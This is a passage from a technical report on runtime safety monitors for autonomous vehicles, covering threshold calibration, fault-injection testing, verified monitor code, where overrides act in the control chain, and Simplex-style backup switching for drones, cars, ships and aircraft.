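The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few flights. With 20 flights and a δ of 5%, the correct position is the 20th. Without the "+ 1", it would be the 19th, and the chance of a false alarm would be 2 in 21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the "+ 1" and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

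One constant threshold for a whole flight is simple but conservative, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes. If a quadrotor's residuals are always high during take-off, those peaks set the threshold and make the monitor insensitive in cruise. A common alternative is to calculate the average score at each moment of the recorded runs and calibrate how far a run may rise above that average. This works well for robots that repeat one task, but a delivery drone's flights differ in length, so they would need to be matched by phase.

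### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits false alarms, but it does not ensure that the monitor will detect a failure (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026). The calibration uses no failures, so even a monitor that produced random numbers could pass it. The same paper adds that the guarantee does not cover false alarms on successful runs in unfamiliar conditions.

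The 5% is also an average over all the sets of flights the engineers might have recorded. For any one set of 99, the true false-alarm rate is usually between 2% and 9%. An operator who calibrates only once may want a stronger guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a binomial calculation to choose a threshold that holds with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 5%, its formula would replace the 95th score with the highest of the 99. The higher threshold delays alarms and misses more failures.

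If engineers have recorded failures, they can also test how well a monitor detects them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests each candidate threshold against two limits, one on false alarms in successful runs and one on failures that don't trigger an alarm in time. If no threshold passes both tests, the method selects none. That seems better than using a monitor with a guaranteed limit on false alarms but an unknown detection rate.

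### Correlated data and changed conditions

The calculation assumes that the recorded and new flights are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. Successive readings within a flight are not exchangeable, because each closely resembles the one before. Keeping only the highest score from each flight avoids this problem but reduces thousands of readings to a single data point.

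*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) calibrated a camera-based position estimate by counting readings rather than runs. It used 481 samples from seven runs and aimed to cover 90% of errors. The researchers acknowledge that the samples are not exchangeable, and they kept a random tenth of each run to weaken the correlation between samples. On one further flight, the calibrated margin covered 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%. This is encouraging, but one flight is weak evidence of how well the margin will cover errors on the next. If each run counted as one sample, a 90% guarantee would require at least nine runs, two more than the study used.

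Conditions also change after calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, a changed environment and different operator behaviour as reasons why the promised rate may not hold in use. If engineers calibrate the quadrotor's monitor in winds of up to 4 m/s and then fly it in 8 m/s winds, the residuals and false alarms both increase. Acting on the monitor can also change the data, because a drone that slows down at every alarm no longer flies as it did in the recordings.

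More data of the same kind cannot fill some gaps. *SCORE* (2026) calibrates the distance that a drone keeps from obstacles in smoke-like conditions. It claims coverage only for obstacles within the sensors' view and range, because an undetected obstacle adds nothing to the score.

### A calibration that allows for change

Zhao and colleagues offer a version for conditions that differ from the recorded ones by a limited amount. One of their measures of this difference is the total variation distance ε, the most that any event's probability can differ between the old and new conditions. If ε is 3%, an event that happened on 2% of recorded flights can happen on at most 5% of new ones. The engineers therefore calibrate for δ − ε instead of δ, and the position in the ranking becomes (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

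One test of the monitor used a drone-swarm simulator in which five drones flew past 14 obstacles. A network predicted the rest of each flight from its first 50 time steps. From that prediction, the monitor calculated a robustness score for a rule about height, obstacles and reaching the goal, then subtracted a margin for prediction error. The margin was set from 500 calibration flights so that the true score would be at least as high as the reduced score on 80% of flights. The calibration flights used a reference speed of 6, and the test flights used 5.9.

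For a rule about one drone, Zhao and colleagues estimated ε at 0.172. The robust method therefore used the 487th smallest of the 500 prediction errors as its margin, whereas ordinary calibration would use the 401st. Over 50 repetitions, the robust method's coverage was centred above the 80% target. In a second test, with a rule that also required the drones to stay in communication, ordinary calibration fell short of the target.

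This protection covers only small changes. A speed change of less than 2% used up most of the permitted 20%. If ε is as large as δ, no finite threshold works, so an operator who wants false alarms on only 5% of flights can allow for a shift of less than 5%. Zhao and colleagues also estimated ε from the test flights themselves, which an operator cannot do before the vehicle enters service. The method is most useful for showing how much change a threshold can withstand, but it cannot establish that the change will stay within that limit.

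### Monitors that allow for errors in their own models

The model that a learned monitor uses to estimate risk can also be uncertain. The monitor by Skurka and colleagues accounts for this by storing a range for each probability and using the worst value in it. On all but one of the smaller problems, it missed fewer dangerous sequences at every alarm threshold than an ideal monitor with the true probabilities. It did so by slightly overestimating risk, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's.

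The advantage was clearest in a test built around situations that almost never occur in training, where a model with single probabilities rated some high-risk sequences as low-risk.

Wide ranges also show where to collect more data. Skurka and colleagues run more simulations near sequences whose highest and lowest risk estimates are far apart, and stop when the average gap is small enough. On one problem, this matched ordinary sampling after exploring about two-thirds as many states, but on another it made little difference. In one of the two-robot problems, a risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the model with single probabilities, but this still fits into a 100-millisecond cycle.

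A monitor can also check the learned model while the vehicle is moving. Some controllers come with a certificate, a function of the vehicle's state meant to prove that the vehicle will stay safe. A neural-network certificate can be wrong, and checking it for every possible state takes too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check it only for the states the vehicle could reach in the next few moments. If the monitor takes a reading every ε seconds (here a time, not a distance between distributions), completes each check before the next reading and needs h seconds for a safe response, it must look at least 2ε + h seconds ahead. For a car that takes 2.5 seconds to stop and a monitor that takes ten readings a second, that is 2.7 seconds. Their case study was a simulated satellite rendezvous, with no traffic. The region a car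 and its neighbours could reach in 2.7 seconds may be so large that the check often fails even though nothing is wrong.

### Replay and simulation

Replaying recorded journeys is the cheapest way to test a monitor. The recordings contain real sensor noise and real weather, so they are good for estimating false alarms, provided the engineers did not use them to set the threshold. But they usually contain few failures. A replayed vehicle also cannot respond to an alarm, so the test does not show whether braking at that moment would have helped.

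In simulation the vehicle can respond, and a crash does no damage. The results are more useful the closer the simulated software is to the real software. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) tested a drone monitor against the complete PX4 autopilot, a widely used open-source flight program, and simulated only the aircraft and its surroundings. The monitor ran as a separate program and used only the standard telemetry that real drones transmit, so it could be used with a real drone without access to the autopilot's internals. However, both programs ran on one computer, and a monitor on the ground would also have to handle a slow or interrupted radio link.

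### Fault injection and hardware tests

Because failures are rare, engineers test monitors with fault injection. They disable a sensor, delay a message or corrupt a value, then check whether the monitor raises an alarm in time.

A drone with ten sensors on a five-minute flight, where any sensor can fail at any tenth of a second, has 30,000 possible single failures. Testing each in its own flight would take 2,500 hours, and there are about 400 million combinations of two failing sensors. *Avis* (2021), a testing tool for drone firmware, reduces the number of tests by concentrating on changes of flight mode, such as the switch from take-off to cruise. Failures within one mode tend to have similar effects, whereas a failure during a change can cause different code to run. The tool simulates only sensors that stop working and report the failure. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong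 values is harder to detect and needs separate tests.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* similarly injects faulty mission commands near checkpoints and restricted zones, where a wrong command can soon make the mission impossible. It also counts how often the monitor rejects a good command.

Some faults appear only on the vehicle's own computer. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, that computer runs the real software while a simulator supplies the sensor data and receives the commands. The test can reveal checks that finish in time on a workstation but sometimes finish late on the smaller machine, where they share the processor with perception and planning.

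Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, used such a set-up for driving software. They delayed or dropped camera frames, misaligned cameras and flipped individual bits in the processors. The share of completed missions depended heavily on what the car was doing:

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
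| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The experiment tested the driving software, not a monitor, but it shows why a monitor's alarm threshold should depend on the manoeuvre. A threshold of 10% dropped frames might be tolerable for a car following another but would be far too high for one that is overtaking. Engineers who inject the fault only during easy driving would not discover this.

Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write the fault tests, and estimate that this cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. The generated tests reproduced the general trends, but with 10% of frames dropped, the overtaking success rate was 62.3%, almost eight percentage points higher than in the hardware tests. Generated tests are a good way to find cases worth testing, but the final figures should come from the hardware.

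### Field trials and rare failures

Field trials expose the monitor to conditions that the simulator left out, such as vibration, glare and radio interference. Engineers can still inject faults in these trials if the consequences are harmless. In *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), a palm-sized quadrotor flew in an indoor arena with marked no-fly zones while the researchers added false offsets to one of the position signals that the monitor received. They had tuned the monitor on 50 separate sequences without attacks. An overhead camera system provided accurate drone positions for comparison. An indoor arena has no wind, so the threshold would need recalibrating before outdoor use.

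Field trials alone can seldom show that a monitor detects rare failures. To conclude with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of dangerous flights, a tester needs 59 dangerous flights, all of them caught, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one flight in 1,000 is dangerous, that takes about 59,000 flights. Showing at least 99% detection with the same confidence takes 299 dangerous flights, or about 299,000 flights in all. If the monitor misses one dangerous flight, the 95% detection target requires 93 dangerous flights instead of 59.

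The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the detection rate because safe flights are plentiful. About 3,000 safe flights without a false alarm are enough to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. It therefore makes sense to measure false alarms in the field and detection mainly with injected faults and simulation. The measured detection rate then applies only to the failures engineers thought to inject, and real failures may be harder to detect.

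### Errors in the monitor's own code

A monitor with a good rule and threshold can still fail because of a programming error. Engineers often write rules in a compact specification language and let a compiler translate them into the C code that runs on the vehicle, so a fault in the compiler can change a rule without anyone noticing.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a tool that looks for such faults. It works with Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for drones and other experimental vehicles. Each time Copilot generates C code, the tool tries to prove that the code does the same as the specification. The proof has three parts:

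- The specification and the code start with matching values in memory.
- If their values match before a time step, they match after it, whatever the sensors report.
- At each step, both raise the same alarms with the same data.

Together these imply that the two agree for as long as the monitor runs. The tool turns each part into small logical statements and passes them to an automatic solver. It produced five statements about the start and 44 about each step for a simple thermostat that averages five temperature readings.

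The tool found bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and incorrect code generation. In one case, a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero in the generated C code, although the specification said 0. A monitor that used this function to tell whether another aircraft was approaching could have given the wrong answer when the distance was constant. The developers have fixed all the reported bugs.

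Scott and colleagues also applied the tool to two aerospace monitors. One checks whether an unmanned aircraft is keeping well clear of other traffic, and its main proof took less than a second. The other flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite navigation signal. For these flights, the team also ran randomised tests for crashes and measured time and memory use, which the proof does not cover.

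The proof also depends on other software being correct. The tool examines code compiled by Clang without optimisation, but the vehicle may run code built with a different compiler or stronger optimisation. By default, the tool shows that both versions perform the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, not that rounding errors are small enough. It also assumes that the user's code for responding to alarms does not overwrite the monitor's memory.

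Translating a rule correctly into code does not correct mistakes in the rule itself. If an engineer types 0.5 m instead of 5 m as the distance from the fence, the tool will prove that the C code enforces 0.5 m. Scott and colleagues treat checking the rule as a separate task, for which replaying recorded flights is a good start. Learned monitors such as EvoEye add another difficulty, because no short specification defines the right output for every input. A proof could show that the code runs the trained network exactly as designed, but the evidence that its alarms are right still has to come from tests.

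## Choosing where to intervene in the navigation and control system

An alarm can prevent harm only if it changes the commands that reach the motors, brakes or rudder. Engineers can make that change at any of several points between the sensors and the actuators. Intervening earlier usually leaves more time, but it doesn't cover errors introduced by software after that point.

### Five points along the chain

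The table compares the five usual places to intervene. A setpoint is a target for the autopilot, such as a speed or a heading.

| Where the monitor acts | Error it can stop | Error it misses | Time before the vehicle moves wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | A frozen camera feed | A pedestrian whom the network misses in a clear image | Often seconds, while the vehicle follows its last good plan |
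| Perceived objects | A pedestrian who vanishes from the object list for one frame | A bad plan around a correctly detected pedestrian | Slightly less, because perception has used some of it |
| Planned trajectory | A path that mounts the kerb | An obstacle missing from the object list | Up to the length of the plan, such as 3 s for a car |
| Autopilot setpoint | A velocity that would take a drone through its fence | A motor that does not respond | A fraction of a second |
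| Actuator command | A sudden jump to full steering lock | A smooth command that steers towards a wall | Less still |

The monitor's response also depends on where it intervenes. A monitor that rejects sensor data needs another source to replace it. A monitor at the object list can add missing objects. For example, if the lidar shows a solid shape that the camera network did not report, the monitor can list it as an unknown obstacle for the planner to avoid. The car then keeps driving normally, but only if the planner is sound. A monitor that rejects a trajectory needs another plan, perhaps from a simpler planner.

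A single actuator command contains very little information about whether it is safe. The same command to hold the steering straight is right on a straight road and dangerous on a bend. Checks at the actuators therefore mostly limit how large a command is and how fast it changes.

### Where every command passes

Most overrides act on the setpoint or the actuator command, because every command has to pass through these last stages of the navigation and control system. A check on the planned trajectory would miss a bug in the software that follows the trajectory, or a remote operator's command that bypassed the planner.

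A check at this end also works the same way whether a human pilot or a neural network produced the command. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The aircraft's collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

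Engineers must recalibrate a monitor that reads a network's internal values whenever they retrain the network, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that they do not have to verify the override again when the primary controller changes. They should still repeat the replay tests, because a new controller may fly closer to the limits and trigger more overrides.

### A drone's autopilot

Learned controllers for drones often run on a companion computer that sends commands to the autopilot. *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* describes how the PX4 autopilot accepts external setpoints at several levels, from position and velocity through attitude and rotation rate down to individual motors. The level determines how much trusted software remains between the learned controller and the propellers. With a position setpoint, PX4 calculates the velocity, tilt and motor commands itself, whereas direct motor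 commands bypass all of its control loops.

PX4 requires a signal from the external computer at least twice a second. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, PX4 stops following the computer's commands and lands or takes another prepared action. The signal shows only that the computer is still transmitting. When the computer communicates through ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, it sends this signal and the setpoint in separate messages. If the neural network freezes while the signal continues, the drone can keep flying at the last velocity it received. A monitor therefore also needs to check the age of the setpoint.

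Switching to another mode may not stop a faulty controller either. PX4 cannot distinguish ROS 2 messages from its own internal ones, so a controller that keeps transmitting after the switch can interfere with whatever has taken over. According to the documentation, the result could be catastrophic. An override that changes the mode must therefore also block the old controller's messages.

A newer PX4 interface, still partly experimental, reduces this risk. It lets only one external program control the vehicle at a time and connects that program to the autopilot's failsafes, its automatic responses to faults. If the external program crashes, a built-in mode takes over, whereas PX4's *Flight Modes (Developers)* warns that a crash in a built-in mode may bring down the vehicle. This is a good reason to run an unproven network outside the autopilot. However, the interface also lets a program postpone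 non-essential failsafes, for example so that a low battery does not interrupt a winch. Anyone assessing the drone should ask which failsafes the learned controller can postpone.

People choosing where to intervene should also ask which failsafes are switched on. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the autopilot can detect that the drone has flipped or lost a motor, but by default it does not end the flight in response.

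### The gate to a car's steering and brakes

In a driverless car, the equivalent point is the drive-by-wire interface, which converts electronic commands into steering and braking. Autoware, an open-source driving system, places a gate in front of it. Autoware's *Control component design* explains that the gate selects one source of commands: the software that follows the planned trajectory, a remote or local operator, or the emergency function. According to Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, the gate then limits speed, steering and acceleration, and how quickly the steering and acceleration can change. It also reports when a limit is active. Frequent reports are a useful monitoring signal because they suggest that upstream software is producing bad commands.

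None of these limits accounts for what is in front of the car. A steady command to continue at 15 m/s passes the gate even if a lorry has stopped ahead. Autoware has separate checkers for likely collisions and lane departures. They report to the wider system, which can send an emergency command through the gate.

Errors can also arise after the gate. The gate handles general quantities such as acceleration so that it can work on different cars, and an adapter uses a lookup table to convert these into pedal positions. If the table overestimates the strength of the brakes, a correct command to brake at 6 m/s² produces weaker braking, which a monitor can detect only by measuring the car's motion.

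The driver-assistance system openpilot has a gate for control messages on separate hardware, so a crash in the driving software need not disable it. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes a small microcontroller between the driving software and the car's internal message network. Code on the microcontroller decides whether control messages may pass, and begins to allow them when the driver turns on cruise control.

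### A ship's autopilot and dynamic positioning

A ship's autopilot compares the chosen heading with the compass and moves the rudder to correct the difference. The conventional controller on the *Sim2Sea* boat works similarly, steering to the headings that a learned policy chooses. The heading is a convenient place to intervene because it is a single number and a heavy boat takes several seconds to turn. However, the heading does not fully determine where the boat goes, so the monitor also needs the speed and an estimate of the current.

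Dynamic positioning holds a vessel at a chosen position and heading by running its thrusters against wind, waves and current. A learned controller can steer the vessel by sending the system a series of target positions, and a monitor can check each target and the path to it. If the monitor rejects a target or path, the system can stop the vessel and hold it there. This depends on accurate position measurements. If the measured position drifts slowly east, the system will drive the vessel west while its display shows the vessel holding still.

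### What an end-to-end network removes

PX4's *Neural Networks* describes an experimental module that replaces the autopilot's whole control structure with a neural network. The network receives 15 numbers, which give the drone's distance from its target, its orientation, its velocity and its rotation, and outputs a force for each of the four motors. A conventional controller would calculate a desired velocity, tilt and rotation rate in between, and a monitor could limit each of them. With the network, a monitor can limit only the target and the motor forces.

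Motor forces are hard to judge without other information. If a level drone's four motors produce a total force equal to its weight, the drone stays at the same height. If the drone is tilted by 30°, the same forces accelerate it sideways at 4.9 m/s² and let it sink. A monitor at the motors therefore needs the drone's attitude and velocity, and a model to predict the effect of many successive commands.

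*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) reports that the rest of the autopilot's functions remain available, so a monitor can still watch the drone's position and speed and switch to the conventional controller. However, it can do so only after the drone has started to move wrongly, whereas a check on the desired velocity could have acted beforehand.

In a car, a network that maps camera images directly to steering also removes the object list and the plan. Engineers can restore some of what is lost by adding an independent obstacle detector, or by using a network that outputs a trajectory and leaves steering to conventional software. The second option keeps a useful place to intervene and still lets them train perception and planning together.

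### Separate processors, power and sensors

A monitor is of little use if the same fault disables both it and the controller. An older PX4 guide, *Flight Termination Configuration*, says that the autopilot's parachute trigger is not an independent system, because it fails if the autopilot crashes or loses power. PX4 also accepts a trigger signal from an external device, which can make the decision independently, but the intervention still depends on the autopilot to act on the signal.

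The *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describes an option for fixed-wing aircraft in which a second microcontroller ends the flight if the main processor stops communicating. The microcontroller usually does this by putting the aircraft into a deliberate spin. The option was built for a competition whose rules prioritised staying inside the permitted airspace over saving the aircraft. The main processor can also send a pulse ten times a second to an external safety board, so that the board can detect if the processor crashes.

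Waymo has described two ways of duplicating a car's computer. In Waymo (2016), a secondary computer only monitored the main one and brought the car to a safe stop. The newer design in Waymo (2026) has two halves that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other has a fault. Both designs protect against a broken processor, but if the two halves run the same network, they will probably misread the same image. Waymo also lists an independent collision avoidance system, which can slow or stop the car and protects better against that kind of error. The car also has a backup steering motor with its own controller and power supply.

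A few shared causes of failure can cancel most of the benefit of a second system. Suppose the controller and the monitor each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If 5% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together on about one flight in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

The most common shared cause is a sensor. Suppose the quadrotor's fence monitor uses the same satellite navigation receiver as the controller. If the receiver's position is wrong by 20 m, the controller flies the drone 20 m off course, and the monitor, despite its separate processor and battery, still calculates that the drone is safely inside the fence.

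A second satellite navigation receiver helps if the first one breaks. Recent versions of PX4 can compare two receivers and report a fault if their positions differ by more than 5 m horizontally for two seconds in flight. A second receiver helps much less against a false signal that both accept, because both may then report the same wrong position. Comparing the position with camera images of the ground would be a more independent check. An assessor therefore has to trace each measurement the monitor uses back to its source, because a list of components is not enough to establish independence.

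### A half-second budget

The time between an error and its correction is the sum of several delays. For the delivery quadrotor flying at 12 m/s, an illustrative budget is:

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 50 ms | 0.6 m |
| Detection | 200 ms | 2.4 m |
| Switching to the new command | 50 ms | 0.6 m |
| Actuator response, until braking takes effect | 200 ms | 2.4 m |
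| Total | 500 ms | 6.0 m |

Adding the quadrotor's 18 m stopping distance and its 5 m margin at the fence gives 29 m, so the fence rule from earlier becomes

G(d − 5 − 0.5v − v²/(2a) ≥ 0)

In a field 50 m wide, the drone is never more than 25 m from the nearer side, so it could fly towards that side at no more than about 10.8 m/s.

PX4's ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed it. The development version adds an inner fence. The documentation recommends placing it at least v²/(2a) inside the outer one, which is 18 m for this quadrotor, with extra room for wind, position error and control delays. The half-second budget accounts for 6 m of that extra room. If the drone also had to wait two seconds for its receivers' readings to disagree, it would travel another 24 m.

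The budget has to use the longest delay at each stage, because an average hides the late checks. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno tested a virtual fence on a small indoor drone, flown by a person with a game controller who stood in for an unpredictable learned controller. The fence check used an automatic solver, and they could not guarantee how long it would take. They therefore added a timer that commanded a hover just before each deadline if the answer was late, which kept the drone inside the fence. The late answer still arrived, based on an old position, so the designers of such a system also have to decide when to discard it.

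The 6 m figure is also correct only if the drone's speed stays constant. If a faulty controller accelerates at 4 m/s² throughout the half second, the drone travels 6.5 m and reaches 14 m/s. It then needs 24.5 m to stop, for a total of 31 m instead of 24 m. A speed limit in the autopilot would prevent this, but a network that commands the motors directly bypasses that limit.

Checking a command before releasing it avoids much of the delay. If the monitor holds each velocity setpoint for 50 ms while it checks where the setpoint would take the drone, it can block any that would take it through the fence. Good setpoints also arrive 50 ms late, which a delivery drone can probably tolerate. The racing drone's network sends motor commands every 2 ms, so a check on those would have to be at least 25 times faster.

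## Replacing or correcting unsafe commands

A monitor that blocks a command must send a replacement. Some runtime assurance systems switch the vehicle to a backup controller. Others, called safety filters, change the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. Either way, the system must determine at every moment whether the vehicle can still avoid breaking a rule.

### The constraint set and the safe set

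Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the vehicle is not breaking a rule. The safe set contains only those constraint-set states from which the vehicle can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not in the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

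For a vehicle heading straight at a stationary obstacle, the edge of the safe set is the braking distance used in the earlier examples. A vehicle that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a stops in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers

(v/2) × (v/a) = v²/(2a)

If d is the gap to the obstacle, the constraint set is d ≥ 0 and the safe set is d ≥ v²/(2a). A real vehicle also travels vρ metres during its reaction time ρ, so the smallest safe gap is

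d = vρ + v²/(2a)

The table applies this to the three example vehicles, using the half-second reaction time from the quadrotor's budget for all of them.

| Vehicle | Speed | Braking | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery quadrotor | 12 m/s | 4 m/s² | 6 m | 18 m | 24 m |
| Driverless car | 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 7.5 m | 18.75 m | 26.25 m |
| Survey boat | 8 m/s | 0.4 m/s² | 4 m | 80 m | 84 m |

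The survey boat has not broken any rule when it is 50 m from a pier, but it can no longer avoid a collision by braking alone. It may still be safe if it has room to turn away. The safe set therefore depends on which manoeuvres the backup controller can perform, as well as on the vehicle.

### The Simplex switch

The Simplex architecture, on which the ASTM standard F3269 for unmanned aircraft was first based, puts a switch between the two controllers and the vehicle. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the system repeats four steps:

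1. Read the primary controller's command.
2. Predict the vehicle's state one cycle later if it follows that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, send the command.
4. Otherwise, send the backup controller's command.

Suppose the quadrotor is flying towards a wall at 12 m/s, its system runs ten cycles a second, and braking takes effect instantly. When the wall is 20 m away, the primary controller issues a command to hold speed. One cycle later the gap would be 18.8 m, which is more than the 18 m needed to stop, so the system sends the command. In the next cycle, the same command would reduce the gap to 17.6 m, so the system rejects it and brakes. The drone stops 0.8 m from the wall.

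If the primary controller had instead commanded an acceleration of 4 m/s² when the gap was 20 m, the system would have rejected the command immediately. Executing it would have brought the drone to 12.4 m/s with 18.8 m left, and the drone would have needed 19.2 m to stop.

A vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there, because the system accepts only commands that lead to another safe state, and the backup can keep the vehicle safe from any state in the set. This holds however the primary controller chooses its commands, so the arrangement suits learned controllers.

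Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, turn this argument into conditions that a theorem prover can check. The NASA team treats the primary controller as a black box and requires proof that:

- The vehicle starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup can take over.
- The vehicle stays safe under the primary controller between checks, and is in a state the backup can handle whenever the monitor's condition fails.
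- The backup keeps the vehicle safe from any such state for as long as it runs.

The calculation of when to switch must include the delay between checks. In one of the team's examples, one drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. Suppose their speeds differ by up to 12 m/s, the follower brakes at 4 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. The follower could close 6 m before the next check and 18 m while braking, so the monitor must switch when the gap is still 24 m larger than the minimum. The formula printed in the paper gives only 17.5 m, and its result gets smaller as checks become less frequent. This may be a misprint, since the team checked its proofs by machine, but an engineer who copied the formula would build a monitor that switches too late.

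### Returning control

An unlatched system returns control to the primary controller as soon as the vehicle is safely inside the limits again. This keeps interruptions short but can cause rapid switching. Suppose the quadrotor brakes at 5 m/s² when the formula assumes 4 m/s². At 12 m/s, each 0.1 s of braking gains 0.3 m of spare distance, while each 0.1 s at constant speed uses 1.2 m. The drone would therefore alternate between 0.4 s of braking and 0.1 s of cruising. Such switching can wear out actuators and disturb other equipment.

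A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. For the quadrotor, that might be a gap at least 10 m longer than the braking distance. Some systems require a person to supervise a computer reset before the primary controller can resume. Slagel and colleagues' proof rules for switching back also require the monitor's own condition to hold again whenever the backup releases control. Otherwise, the primary controller could resume in a state where the backup should immediately take over again.

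### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

The braking formula works for motion in a straight line. There may be no convenient formula for a boat turning in a current or an aircraft rolling out of a dive, so many systems simulate the backup manoeuvre instead. The software predicts where the primary controller's command would take the vehicle, then simulates the backup taking over from there. It accepts the command if the simulated vehicle stays within every limit and ends in a state where it can safely remain.

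For a car or a quadrotor, that final state can be standing still or hovering. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its backup might end in a circle over clear ground. A drone flying at speed V with a bank angle φ turns in a circle of radius V²/(g tan φ), where g is gravitational acceleration. At 20 m/s and 30° of bank, the radius is about 71 m. A drone flying straight at a fence needs at least that much room to turn parallel to the fence, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

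Simulation adapts easily to changes. If the drone picks up a heavy parcel, engineers only need to change the mass in the model, whereas they would have to recalculate a safe set prepared in advance. However, errors grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre, and the software checks only a limited number of points along the path. At 12 m/s with a point every tenth of a second, the points are 1.2 m apart, so the software could miss a thin mast between them unless engineers add a margin.

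Hobbs and colleagues point out that the software proposing the backup manoeuvre does not have to be trustworthy, because the system can save the last manoeuvre that passed the check and use it if the next proposal fails. Even a neural network can propose manoeuvres, provided that the simulation, the check and the software that carries out the saved manoeuvre are reliable.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious student pilot described earlier, is a latched Simplex system that simulates its backup manoeuvre. It predicts the path the F-16 would take during a recovery and compares that path with stored terrain data plus a safety buffer. If the two meet, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then ends the recovery once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

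The collision avoidance system's designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance, even though its purpose is to prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, and pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

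To find out when a recovery feels necessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. Based on the results, the designers count an automatic recovery as justified, rather than a nuisance, if less than 1.5 seconds remain to start a recovery without scraping the ground.

The false-alarm rate matters for unmanned vehicles too. If needless interventions keep delaying deliveries, the operator has a reason to loosen the limits or switch the system off.

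### Supervising a learned taxiing system

Darren Cofer and colleagues at the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace applied runtime assurance to an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer along taxiways. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes one such system, Boeing's TaxiNet. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. Handwritten software converts these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

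Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a system that had to keep an aircraft on the runway or taxiway without too many unnecessary stops. A monitor that relied on the network's position estimate would share its errors, so the paper calls for several different monitors based on conventional algorithms. Some check whether the network's outputs are plausible and consistent, and others check the aircraft's position directly.

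The team tested the system with a simulated defect in the learned component. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents the work as a demonstration of how such technologies could ensure safe operation. "Demonstration" is a fair description, because stopping one known defect doesn't show what share of unknown defects the monitors would catch.

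Collins Aerospace also asks in its slides whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network they supervise. For taxiing, the backup is fairly simple because a slow aircraft can stop, but an independent position estimate accurate enough to enforce a 1.5 m limit may be much harder to provide. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a later flight test in which Cofer's group used runtime assurance with a neural network for collision avoidance.

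### Learning when to switch

Engineers can also train the switching rule. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace. The primary controller was a conventional autopilot, treated as a black box. The backup cut the motors and opened a parachute, so the drone could switch only once. They added random wind, which blew the drone out of the box on about a quarter of flights when the backup was not used.

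At each step, the rule either continued the flight or opened the parachute, depending on the drone's distance from the edges of the box, its velocity and the wind. Training penalised the rule heavily if the drone left the box and less heavily if the parachute opened. Lazarus and colleagues used a weighted sum of these measurements instead of a neural network so that the rule would be easier to verify.

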